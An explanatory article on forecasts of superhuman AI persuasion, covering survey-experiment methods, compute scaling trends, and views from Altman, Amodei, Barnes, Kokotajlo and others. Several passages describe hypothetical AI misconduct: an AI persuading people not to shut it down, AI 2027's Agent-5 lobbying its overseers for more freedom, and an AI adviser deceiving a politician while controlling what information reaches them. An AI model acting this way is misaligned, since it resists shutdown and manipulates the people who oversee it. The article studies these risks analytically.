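# Forecasts of superhuman AI persuasion and what measured scaling trends imply

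## How researchers measure AI persuasion

Superhuman AI persuasion is the predicted ability of AI to change people's opinions or actions more effectively than human persuaders can. Since about 2020, writers on AI risk and heads of AI companies have forecast that AI could reach this point before it matches people in general intelligence. In the weak sense, the term means that an AI persuades better than skilled people at the same task under the same conditions. In the strong sense, it means that an AI could convince most people of almost anything, which is far beyond any person's ability.

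Large experiments now measure some aspects of AI persuasion by testing large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs learn from enormous quantities of text and can then write messages and hold a conversation. Much of the evidence comes from researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their basic method, the randomized survey experiment, predates chatbots and works the same way whether the message comes from an AI, a campaign volunteer or a leaflet.

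### A typical experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this design in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* with 76,977 UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant passed a short writing test and read in a consent form that the study might involve talking to an AI. The software then picked one political issue at random. The participant rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in a few words.

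Next, researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment or control group. The treatment group chats by text with an AI model instructed to argue for a fixed position. Each chat lasts two to ten turns, and in these studies the average was seven turns and nine minutes. The control group has no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rates the same three statements again.

Because participants are assigned to the two groups at random, the groups should be similar in politics, mood and any tendency to give a higher rating the second time. If their average final ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the conversation caused the difference. This difference is the persuasive effect, which researchers report in percentage points (pp), where one point is one unit on the 0 to 100 scale.

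Dropouts can bias the results, because if people irritated by the AI quit, the treatment group will look easier to persuade than it was. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, depending on the study. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with each missing final rating replaced by the person's starting rating, and their main results held.

### An invented example

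All the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI can win support for free bus travel for everyone under 25. Ten of their participants give these ratings:

| Participant | Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Treatment | 20 | 60 | +40 |
| B | Treatment | 35 | 30 | −5 |
| C | Treatment | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| D | Treatment | 60 | 60 | 0 |
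| E | Treatment | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| F | Control | 25 | 35 | +10 |
| G | Control | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| H | Control | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| I | Control | 65 | 75 | +10 |
| J | Control | 70 | 65 | −5 |

Both groups start at an average of 48. The treatment group ends at 57 and the control group at 49, so the persuasive effect is 57 − 49 = 8 pp. This excludes one point of the treatment group's 9-point rise because the control group also rose by one point, without any persuasion.

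Ten people are far too few to trust. Suppose the full experiment has 500 people in each group and the same averages, and that individual changes have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 18 points in the treatment group and 9 in the control group. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate would wobble from one repeat of the experiment to the next, is

√(18²/500 + 9²/500) = √0.81 = 0.9 pp.

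A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here gives 8 ± 1.8 pp, or 6.2 to 9.8 pp. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they built this way would contain the true effect. With 2,000 people in each group, the standard error halves and the interval narrows to between 7.1 and 8.9 pp. Two AI models often differ by only a point or two, so studies that rank them need tens of thousands of participants. Published analyses usually replace the subtraction with a regression that predicts each final rating from the starting rating and the group, but the logic is the same.

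An effect of 8 pp is a difference between group averages, not the share of people who changed their minds. In the table, two of the five people who talked to the AI did not move, one moved away from the AI's position, and only A crossed from opposition to support. The effect was also concentrated among participants who began below 50. Among them, the treatment group rose by 17.5 points on average and the control group by zero, an effect of 17.5 pp. Among everyone else, the effect was under 2 pp.

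Real data show the same pattern, though less sharply. The accepted version of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) reports an average effect of 9.4 percentage points across the conditions tested, and 15.2 among people who initially disagreed. Some of the gap arises because a person who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by only ten points. For the same reason, researchers prefer issues on which the public begins with moderate support.

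Researchers can also measure the share of people who switch sides. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of initial opponents ended up supporting the AI's side. This share is closer to what a campaign cares about, but it does not isolate the effect of persuasion, because some people who first rate just below the midpoint of the scale will rate above it the second time whatever happens in between.

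### What the control group does

A persuasive effect is the difference in opinion between people exposed to persuasion and a control group, so it depends on what the control group did. In the simplest design, the control group does nothing. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 25,982 US adults for their opinion on a policy. Most had just read a short persuasive text, and the control group had read nothing. Participants did not rate the policy beforehand. Random assignment makes the comparison valid without those ratings, but researchers then need more people for the same precision and cannot identify who initially opposed the policy.

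When the control group does nothing, the measured effect of a persuasive AI conversation may not come from its arguments alone. The treatment group also received several minutes of a chatbot's attention and perhaps a hint of what the researchers hoped to see. Researchers can remove part of this problem with an active control, in which the control group chats with an AI about something unrelated. In their 2026 study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic, so that any effect of chatting itself on people's ratings would appear in both groups and cancel out. *DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment on how chatbots influence users' views, used a chat about travel because half of its twelve topics concerned AI chatbots, and merely talking to one might change what people think of them. Even with an active control,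 the treatment group spends longer thinking about the issue, so any shift that people would have reached by their own reflection counts towards the AI's effect.

A poor control does less harm to comparisons between models. If the control group's average is 2 percentage points too low, every model in that experiment looks 2 points more persuasive than it is, but the gaps between models stay the same. An experiment that tests many models against one control therefore gives better evidence on how fast persuasiveness grows than on how persuasive any single model is. Effects from separate experiments are harder to compare because each has its own control, issues and participants.

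### Messages and conversations

A static message is a fixed text that people read but cannot reply to. In a conversation, the participant can object and the AI can answer the objection. In one of the 2025 studies, a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had an effect of 6.9 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with the same model had an effect 3.6 points larger, an increase of about half.

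*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), however, found that interactive exchanges were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Its studies were smaller, and small experiments can easily miss a gap of 3 pp, so the larger study's result deserves more weight. But that result does not show that interaction itself is the cause, because a nine-minute conversation also contains many more words and claims than a 200-word text. For forecasting, this means that a trend measured on static messages may not hold for conversations.

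### Training and effective compute

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model reads trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and learns to predict the next one as the training process adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Post-training is everything afterwards that shapes the model's behavior. It teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and researchers can also use it to make the model more persuasive.

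To isolate the effect of model size on persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues took openly available models of many sizes and gave each the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. They could not do this with commercial models such as GPT-4o or Grok 3, whose developers had already applied their own undisclosed post-training. When two of those models differ in persuasiveness, the cause may be size, post-training or both.

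Researchers express the scale of pre-training as effective compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it took, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Elsewhere the phrase often includes an allowance for better algorithms, but in the persuasion studies it is a plain count. A common approximation, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues set out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), is

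compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how to adjust each parameter costs about twice as much again, or four operations. The smallest model in the 2025 conversation studies, Qwen1.5-0.5B, has 0.5 billion parameters and trained on 2.4 trillion tokens:

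6 × (0.5 × 10⁹) × (2.4 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

The same sum for Llama3-405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵, some 5,000 times as much.

Companies keep the inputs to this calculation secret for commercial models, so the figures are estimates. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, grades each estimate by its likely error. The loosest grade, "speculative", allows for an error of up to a factor of about 31 in either direction, and GPT-4 is an example in the notes. The persuasion studies get their figure for GPT-4.5 by multiplying Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 by ten, based on statements from industry insiders.

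The effective compute count also leaves out post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the same formula to pre-training but counts the compute of the later stages separately. Two models can therefore sit at the same horizontal position on a chart of persuasiveness against effective compute, even if they had very different amounts of post-training.

### Orders of magnitude and the straight line

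The models in the conversation studies span more than four orders of magnitude (tenfold increases) in FLOPs, so an ordinary chart would squeeze nearly all of them against its left edge. A logarithmic axis gives every tenfold increase the same width, so the step from 10²² to 10²³ FLOPs takes up as much room as the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶.

A straight line on such a chart is a log-linear trend, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. Take a made-up slope of 2 pp per order of magnitude and a made-up effect of 5 pp at 10²² FLOPs:

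effect = 5 + 2 × log₁₀(compute / 10²²).

The effect is 7 percentage points (pp) at 10²³ FLOPs, 9 pp at 10²⁴ and 11 pp at 10²⁵. Doubling compute adds only 0.6 pp. Each 2 pp gain takes ten times as much extra compute as the one before. Moving from 10²² to 10²³ takes 9 × 10²² extra FLOPs, and moving from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ takes a thousand times that. The trend is a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, but on an ordinary axis it rises steeply and then flattens, so the same data can be described as "steady gains" or "sharply diminishing returns".

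Slopes from different studies need to be converted to the same units before they can be compared. The static-message experiment measured model size by parameter count on a natural-log scale, where one unit is a factor of about 2.7. The conversation studies measured compute in factors of ten. A slope of 1 percentage point per natural-log unit equals 2.3 percentage points per factor of ten, but this conversion does not account for the difference between parameter count and compute.

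A log-linear trend cannot continue indefinitely on a scale that stops at 100. If the control group averages 49, as in the invented example, the largest possible effect is 51 pp. The trend line therefore applies only to the range researchers measured, and perhaps some distance beyond it.

### What the ratings leave out

Ratings don't measure whether people act, so some researchers measure actions directly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models urged participants to sign real petitions on an outside website with their name and email address. Conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Each point is one more person in a hundred signing, so these figures are not comparable with shifts on a rating scale.

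The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not gather the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05, though with so few data points the usual formula gives a range of about −0.5 to +0.5. Other results from the same experiments also suggest that the two effects are largely separate. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for winning signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

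Signing a petition takes little effort. These experiments do not measure how people vote, and Hackenburg and colleagues include choosing a candidate among the higher-stakes outcomes on which AI's persuasiveness may differ. A rating given minutes after a conversation does not show that a change in belief will last, and follow-up surveys find that much of the shift fades over the following months.

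Finally, the researchers pay their participants to have the conversation. Outside a survey, people can ignore a chatbot that brings up bus fares. The measured effect applies to people who take part, so the influence on a whole population also depends on how many do. An AI that shifts its audience's average opinion by 8 percentage points but reaches one person in a hundred shifts the population's average by 0.08 points.

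## The case that superhuman persuasion comes early

On 24 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to out-persuade people "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that the results might be very strange. Altman did not say when he expected this to happen or why in the post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces.

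He did commit to an order of events, and the order matters. General intelligence here means the ability to do most kinds of intellectual work, and researchers call an AI that matches people at this artificial general intelligence (AGI). If superhuman persuasion comes well before AGI, governments and companies may for years have tools that can change minds but cannot plan or act for long on their own. If the two arrive together, the same systems will also be able to do research and devise strategy, and persuasion may not be their most dangerous ability.

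### What industry leaders predict

Altman came back to the subject on 17 October 2025 in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for *Conversations with Tyler*. He said most people who worry about AI fear either that bad people will use it to do harm or that an AI with its own goals will deliberately seize power. He was more scared by the possibility that AI models "accidentally take over the world". In this scenario almost everyone talks to the same model, which keeps learning from those conversations and over time "just subtly convinces you of something" without anyone intending it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he found people "pretty hard to persuade", and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

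This later worry does not require superhuman skill. Altman said in the same interview that about 10% of the world used ChatGPT each week and guessed that the share might reach 30% within a year. With that many users, even a slight average shift in their views would move world opinion. A single model also pushes all its users the same way and can keep pushing, whereas rival campaigns partly cancel each other out. An experiment that pits an AI against expert persuaders therefore has little bearing on the accidental scenario, which depends on reach.

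Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has moved from caution to alarm about AI persuasion. In April 2024, he discussed the company's persuasion research on The Ezra Klein Show's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* and said its largest model was "almost as good as the set of humans we hired at changing people's minds". He added that those people were not necessarily experts and that the laboratory task was narrow. Card, in *Sociotechnical Considerations*, quotes the answer as fairly circumspect on a topic that invited hype.

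By January 2026 Amodei was predicting something close to superhuman persuasion in the strong sense. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he starts from "AI psychosis", in which users develop or deepen delusions while talking to a chatbot, and "AI girlfriends". If today's models can influence people this strongly, he reasons, much more powerful ones that know a person's daily life and influence them over months or years would probably be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude". He imagines a dictator using such models to secure loyalty, and he says that AI companies could do the same to their own customers. He argues that people would need comparably powerful AI to resist this propaganda, so the outcome would depend on who has it.

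When Cowen asked Altman about AI psychosis, Altman called it "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing". Such rare cases are weak evidence for a claim about most people. A chatbot that feeds the delusions of a few vulnerable users also hasn't led them to a belief someone else chose, which is what a propagandist needs.

Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist and neural network pioneer, reports in *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution* (2025) that most experts expect AI to become "much smarter than humans at almost everything including persuasion" within the next 20 years. He says that if we want to switch off such an AI, "it will persuade us not to". In an interview covered by TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation*, he explained that people manipulate one another in writing all the time, and language models learn to do the same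 from the documents they train on. If he is right, pre-training alone should make larger models more persuasive.

Neither Amodei nor Hinton says that persuasion comes first. Hinton puts it alongside almost every other ability, and Amodei's warning is about AI so advanced that he describes it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". An earlier argument, made two years before Altman's post, does hold that persuasion would arrive ahead of other abilities.

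### Barnes's argument

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, drew heavily on ideas from another researcher, Carl Shulman, in her essay *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She begins by conceding that she knew of no method that reliably changes many people's political beliefs in a short time. Canvassing seemed to have very small effects, propaganda shifted vote share by around 1 or 2 percentage points in the studies she had seen, and only about 5% of Americans had switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

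She thought a shortage of time explained part of this weakness. A campaign gets at most a few minutes with each voter. Friends and partners get years, and their influence is probably much larger, though hard to measure. An AI companion, tutor or assistant could talk to everyone for as long as they liked. An AI no more skilled than an ordinary charismatic person could therefore have effects that no campaign can match, because it would be there every day.

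Companies also have reasons to build such systems even if none intends to manipulate anyone. Barnes put digital advertising at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and propaganda at perhaps tens of billions. The entertainment industry would pay for realistic and attractive characters. Marketing copy and romantic companions were already among the main uses of language models when she wrote. She also thought persuasion could arise unplanned, because a company that trains its AI on customers' approval will tend to get an AI that tells customers what they want to hear.

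Her next step concerns training. Modern AI improves fastest where developers can collect a great many examples of success and failure, and persuasion offers them cheaply. A developer can pay people to chat with the system and then ask what they think. At $20 an hour, a budget of $100 million buys

$100 million ÷ $20 = 5 million hours,

and at six ten-minute chats an hour,

5 million × 6 = 30 million chats.

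That is nearly 400 times the number of people who took part in the large British conversation experiments of 2025. Each chat also yields a measure of whether the persuasion attempt worked, which the developer can use to reward the system.

Superhuman persuasion could come early because persuading someone is a short task. An AI that runs a company or a long project must make plans whose results appear months later, and such delayed rewards make training hard. A persuasive conversation lasts minutes or hours. Barnes argued that even if the developer waits several days to check whether the new opinion has held, learning to persuade is far easier than learning to act in the world over days to years. The system can also imitate skilled human persuaders and use a listener's tone as an early sign of success. Long-range planning could therefore lag behind persuasion by several years.

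Barnes also guessed that much of the skill of persuasion lies in standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and a convincing show of sympathy and shared identity, none of which needs long, consistent reasoning. Later experiments cast some doubt on that guess, because supplying facts was among the most effective strategies. Her conclusion could still hold for a different reason, since language models are good at producing facts in quantity.

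Barnes also set a lower bar for success. An AI only has to win enough trust that the person prefers its advice to other sources and comes back before the effect wears off, rather than change their mind permanently in one conversation. She wondered whether a person's sense of whom to trust might be unusually easy to manipulate, and whether that might partly explain cults. She was more doubtful about planting specific beliefs. Brain damage can make people believe that impostors have replaced their families, but producing a chosen belief is much harder. Likewise, the AI psychosis that Amodei cites does not show that AI could instill chosen beliefs, as the brainwashing he fears would require.

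### Her probabilities and her doubts

Barnes estimated how likely three kinds of system were to become technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, given about $100 million of effort on top of general progress. She gave a 15% chance to "highly competent persuasion", an AI that about half of people would come to trust above their other sources even after being warned that it might be lying. She gave 30% to a companion bot with roughly the influence of a charismatic, opinionated partner, and 30% to an assistant bot that people rely on for advice and for filtering their news. She called these "very made-up numbers".

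The three figures are probabilities of an early arrival. Even a leading advocate of the early case thus gave its most dramatic version, highly competent persuasion, only a 15% chance, and the remaining 85% includes futures in which it becomes possible only a few months before strategic planning, or afterwards. The figures cannot be added, because the same advances might produce more than one of the systems. The chance that at least one arrives early is between 30%, if one of the bots arrives early whenever either of the other systems does, and 75%, if no two ever arrive early together.

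Her doubts explain the low figures. People evolved among others who tried to manipulate them, so easy tricks should be rare. Deliberate attempts at extreme manipulation had failed, including MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War mind-control experiments, though she suspected they were not especially careful. She also worried about the easily collected feedback on which her case depends, because what people say just after a conversation may not be what they believe or act on later. The petition experiments support this worry, since they found that shifting opinions and winning signatures were largely separate. A system trained on 30 million immediate ratings might be excellent at changing ratings but only ordinary at changing what people do. Follow-up surveys could correct for this, but they would cost more per example.

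The remaining doubt is that even if persuasive AI arrives on schedule, AGI might follow so soon that the interval hardly matters. In that case, Barnes wrote, people should worry mainly about AI systems that seek power, which would use manipulation as one tool among several. She judged the whole threat from persuasion to be perhaps a tenth as large as the standard danger of AI systems whose goals their makers fail to control.

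### Early but gradual

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led a forecasting group, argued a year before Barnes that superhuman persuasion would come early but not suddenly. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), he quotes a disaster scenario in which "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane" (memes here are ideas that spread from person to person), but says he does not expect it. He thought progress would probably be "gradual and slow" and that defences would improve too. He expected society to get worse at reasoning together, but by an amount that "isn't huge".

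Kokotajlo nevertheless thought the balance might tip towards persuasion before other kinds of world-changing AI appeared. His post, written at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, gives several reasons. Recommendation feeds and targeted advertising were already weak persuasion tools, and they were improving along with the AI behind them. Past propagandists got slow, noisy feedback, whereas software can learn continuously from millions of conversations. He expected this to make possible intricate strategies that no human has had the data to refine. For instance, a program might learn that people of a certain type give way on one argument if it first raises a different one and then changes the subject.

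He argued that modest gains are enough to do harm. He wrote that a tool making requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal because political movements would use it to spread and to keep their members loyal. He feared this would leave the world less able to notice and solve its problems, including the problems of AI. He gave a 5% chance that this would prove more important than controlling advanced AI.

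Altman's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are compatible. AI could overtake human persuaders early even if each new model is only slightly more persuasive than the last and people never suddenly lose their ability to resist. The measured trends are mostly evidence about whether progress is gradual. They cannot settle whether superhuman persuasion will arrive before general intelligence, because that depends equally on how fast AI's other abilities improve.

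### A scenario in which persuasion comes late

In 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop, with a different order of events from Altman's post. The fictional company OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027 and one that outperforms the best human AI researchers by August. Its newest system, Agent-5, does not become better at office politics than any group of humans until November, in a section titled "Superhuman Politicking". An AI that beats the best human at every cognitive task follows in December.

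A leaked memo in the October chapter does mention remarkable persuasion abilities in an earlier system, but that system is already a superhuman researcher. Persuasion therefore leads general superintelligence by a few months at most, because the scenario's central assumption is that AI takes over AI research and speeds it up enormously. That leaves no room for the lead of several years that Barnes had considered plausible. If the assumption holds, persuasion would be the main problem only briefly, even if it is the easier skill.

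The scenario also claims less about ability than its heading suggests. *AI 2027* says it is "intentionally not claiming" that a superintelligent AI could convince anyone of anything, and it leaves open whether one could do so to a typical person sitting at a screen. Agent-5 wins more freedom by ordinary lobbying. The committee that oversees it already believes that it is safe, rivals in China are only months behind, and the AI can produce evidence for its side faster than anyone can examine it. *AI 2027* notes that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good as a typical corporate lobbyist. The scenario therefore tells us little about whether extreme persuasion is possible, but it suggests that a trusted AI might not need it to gain more freedom.

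### Combining the best human persuaders

Scott Alexander, who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, defends the possibility of superhuman persuasion in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. After some debate, the scenario team ended up "weakly predicting it's possible". Alexander argues that persuasion is a normal human skill that some people learn better than others, and that an AI able to design starships but unable to learn to handle people would be as strange as something from old science fiction. He thinks an AI could at least combine the abilities of very different persuaders, such as Bill Clinton's charm, Otto von Bismarck's statecraft and Taylor Swift's hold on her fans.

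An invented example shows what combining can and cannot add. Take three persuaders, each of whom can win over 20% of an audience. An AI that could imitate all three, and knew which approach to use on each listener, would win over:

- 20%, if all three persuaders succeed with the same people;
- about 49%, if their successes are independent of one another (1 − 0.8³ = 0.488);
- 60%, if no listener responds to more than one of them.

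The gain depends on how much people differ in who can persuade them. Alexander thinks they do differ, since a reader who is immune to "slick-hair and white-teeth" charisma probably has a favorite writer who could persuade them. The AI must also know which approach suits each person, so the argument relies on personalization working.

Alexander also argues that the best human is unlikely to mark the limit of what is possible. Charisma, like running speed, probably follows a bell curve, on which about one person in a billion is six standard deviations above average. A population of eight billion should therefore contain about eight such people, and on this view Usain Bolt and Bill Clinton are the kind of extremes to expect in a sample of that size. If a law of nature capped human speed just above Bolt's, many good athletes would be bunched near the cap, and they are not. It would be a remarkable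 coincidence if the most charismatic person alive had the highest possible charisma.

This is a good reason to expect some room above the best human, but it doesn't show how much. The comparison with running is imperfect, because a sprinter's time depends mostly on the sprinter, while persuasion depends on a listener who can refuse. Even a much better persuader might win over few more people if those still unconvinced have firm reasons for their view. Alexander warns against reading his claim as a godlike power to hypnotize everyone. He means a step or two beyond Steve Jobs, on a scale that runs from a popular schoolmate through a very good salesman to Jobs.

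### Why a slight advantage might be enough

Even slightly superhuman persuasion could matter if the AI used it on the right people. The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that because Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over countries with human abilities, an AI could choose human allies and help them do the same. The writer is answering a friend who held that society adapts to new tricks and that anyone who grabs for power meets resistance. The writer also responds to the objection that such men were mainly lucky, arguing that an AI could back many candidates at once, drop those who fail and wait years for a crisis, as Lenin did.

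The shortest route the post describes is for an AI to persuade the head of an AI company. These leaders already expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone else, tend to favor what they helped make. Their companies' models write software that runs almost everywhere and talk to nearly a billion people. An AI that won over one such leader would gain access to all of this without having to persuade the public.

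History shows that human persuasion can be enough to take over a state, but not that anyone can do so reliably, because the list of dictators leaves out everyone who tried and failed, and the failures alert others to the danger. Some readers of the post also objected that if many people have access to persuasive AI, more of them will compete for influence, and power might spread out instead of concentrating. The argument for a slight advantage is strongest when one AI, or one group, is ahead of the rest.

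An early 2026 post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, emphasizes trust over eloquence as a source of persuasive power. It describes a hypothetical politician whose AI adviser has repeatedly been right. Once, the politician ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI reports that a longtime human adviser is secretly disloyal. Staff memos, a think-tank report and letters from voters seem to agree, but they all trace back to the same AI. When the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the AI gives a weak one.

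The writer believes that a powerful AI in this position could get most people to accept something "slightly crazy", though probably not that 1 + 1 = 3. The writer answers three objections. The first is that governments might be slow to adopt AI, but the Pentagon was already bringing commercial models onto its networks in January 2026. The second is that people resist claims that are inconvenient to believe, but politicians who trust a highly capable adviser will tend to outperform those who don't, so believing the adviser will be in their interest. The third is that the truth will come out, but it may not if the AI also decides which messages the politician sees. A competing AI could expose the lie if it were inclined to and someone had put it in a position to do so. People can arrange the second condition, so the scenario is less inevitable than the story suggests.

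Alex Kastner wrote a scenario in which the head of an AI company rises to political power with the help of an AI that has superhuman political ability. But he, too, tentatively thought that the ability of the best humans might be enough, given other advantages such as knowing what every person involved wants and knows.

These arguments make a small advantage look more dangerous, but they give little support to Altman's predicted order of events. Both posts assume an AI that already surpasses people at most work, and its reputation for good advice comes from that wider competence. A system that could only persuade would not have earned the politician's trust, and someone else would have to decide whom it should target. Survey experiments also provide little evidence about the scenario, because they measure the average shift in opinion among thousands of strangers after one short conversation.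 No experiment has tested a disloyal adviser's influence on heads of government.

### Dates and tests

The forecasts differ in what they predict, and only some of them set a date.

| Forecast | Prediction | When | Can anyone test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2020 | Persuasion tools improve gradually and gain somewhat on defences | Before other transformative AI; no year | Partly: experiments can track persuasiveness, but society's ability to reason has no agreed measure |
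| Barnes, 2021 | 15%, 30% and 30% chances for three kinds of system | Possible in 5–10 years, so about 2026–2031, and a year before strategic planning | Yes, with long trials and an agreed date for strategic planning |
| Altman, 2023 | Superhuman persuasion precedes superhuman general intelligence | No year | The persuasion half, yes; the order, only later |
| AI 2027, 2025 | AI beats any group of humans at office politics | November 2027 in the story | Yes, by people inside the company |
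| Alexander, 2025 | Persuasion beyond the best humans is possible (a weak prediction) | With superintelligence | Only once such an AI exists |
| Altman, 2025 | One popular model shifts opinion by accident | No year | With difficulty: few people would be left unexposed for comparison |
| Hinton, 2025 | AI far surpasses people at almost everything, persuasion included | Within 20 years, so by 2045 | Yes, against skilled humans |
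| Amodei, 2026 | AI could brainwash many or most people | With much more powerful AI and months or years of contact | Only in part: a full test would be unethical |

One part of this table is already out of date, because the persuasion half of Altman's 2023 forecast has come true in the weak sense of superhuman persuasion. The 2026 experiments on expert persuaders, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people on policy questions and donations to charity, met that standard for the tasks tested. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called their evidence that AI out-persuades experts definitive in the June issue 462 of his newsletter *Import AI*, under the headline "Superpersuasion" (Clark, 2026).

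It is still unclear how far superhuman persuasion precedes general intelligence. Altman never said how long "well before" meant or how to recognise general intelligence, which people will date differently depending on how they define it. Barnes's version is easier to check because she described an AI that can plan across many areas over months, well enough to automate about 90% of a chief executive's job. Her systems must also hold people's trust for days or their attachment for months, which a nine-minute conversation with a paid stranger cannot show.

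## The case that persuasion will stay limited

Many researchers who study how people form opinions doubt that AI will ever persuade on the scale Amodei fears. Some argue that evolution made people hard for strangers to manipulate. Others point out that well-funded human persuaders have rarely had more than small effects. Still others say that most messages, however good, fail because hardly anyone pays attention to them.

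Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the others, though people often treat them as one. An AI could argue better than anyone alive and still change few minds if few people listened. The arguments also lead to different predictions about future models, so an experiment can count against one without weakening the others.

### Evolved resistance to manipulation

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research organisation CNRS, set out the evolutionary argument in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, crediting it to the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague. Communication survives only if it benefits both speakers and listeners on average. If listeners usually lost by listening, natural selection would favour those who paid no attention, just as animals that live in dark caves can lose their sight. Humans listen to each other constantly, so our ancestors must have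 rejected enough bad information for listening to be worthwhile.

Mercier thinks humans started out suspicious and became more willing to accept what others tell them. Other great apes are much more suspicious than we are, and a chimpanzee will usually ignore a person who points to where something is. Humans could safely become more open because they check both the claim and the person making it. Mercier calls this "open vigilance".

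Vigilant people still change their minds. Mercier describes experiments in which people feel sure of a wrong answer to a logic puzzle, yet give it up quite easily once someone shows them a sound argument. People resist claims they cannot check when they come from someone they have no reason to trust. Barnes accepted this, and it was one reason her probabilities were low.

Studies of false news support Mercier. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review of AI's effect on elections, cites an analysis covering 40 countries and more than 194,000 participants. On average, people were good at telling false news from true, and their usual mistake was to doubt true stories.

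If the evolutionary argument is right, better models should become more persuasive mainly by offering better evidence and reasons. They should be less persuasive the more a person stands to lose by adopting a belief. People should also grow warier as they learn what AI can do. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier, suggested that a world of slick and untrustworthy content would end in "mass indifference and mass stubbornness" rather than mass persuasion, and Mercier agreed. Researchers could test for growing wariness by repeating an experiment with the same model every few years and seeing whether its effect falls.

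The argument concerns only what benefits listeners on average. It implies that people have good defences against beliefs that would ruin them, but weaker ones against false beliefs that do them almost no harm. Being wrong about national policy does most people almost no harm, since one person's view rarely changes what the government does. The argument is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt brainwashing than to doubt the shifts of several points that survey experiments measure.

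Wiblin also raised the objection that evolution prepared people for a world that no longer exists. For example, the tastes that led our ancestors to a healthy diet can mislead us when food scientists design our snacks. Mercier replied that the mismatch is smaller than it sounds, because even overweight people typically exceed their calorie needs by only about 10%. He added that the main error today is rejecting accurate information, since people who distrust vaccines have usually heard the correct account. But the diet comparison gives his view little support, because people become overweight by eating slightly too much every day. An AI that misled its users slightly every day might also have a large effect over time.

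Maynard (2026) makes a more specific version of the objection in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, arguing that people judge speakers by cues such as fluency, warmth and whether the speaker has something to gain. A person who talks fluently about a difficult subject has usually studied it, and one who attends closely to your problem is making an effort. A language model can do both very easily. It also has no commission to earn or election to win, although the company behind it may have its own interests. A chatbot could therefore escape people's suspicion without anyone intending to deceive them.

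Maynard presents this as a hypothesis. Surprisingly, it implies that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable. He also notes that much of our vigilance is learned. People learned to discount advertising over the twentieth century, and they might learn to discount chatbots faster than they could evolve to do so.

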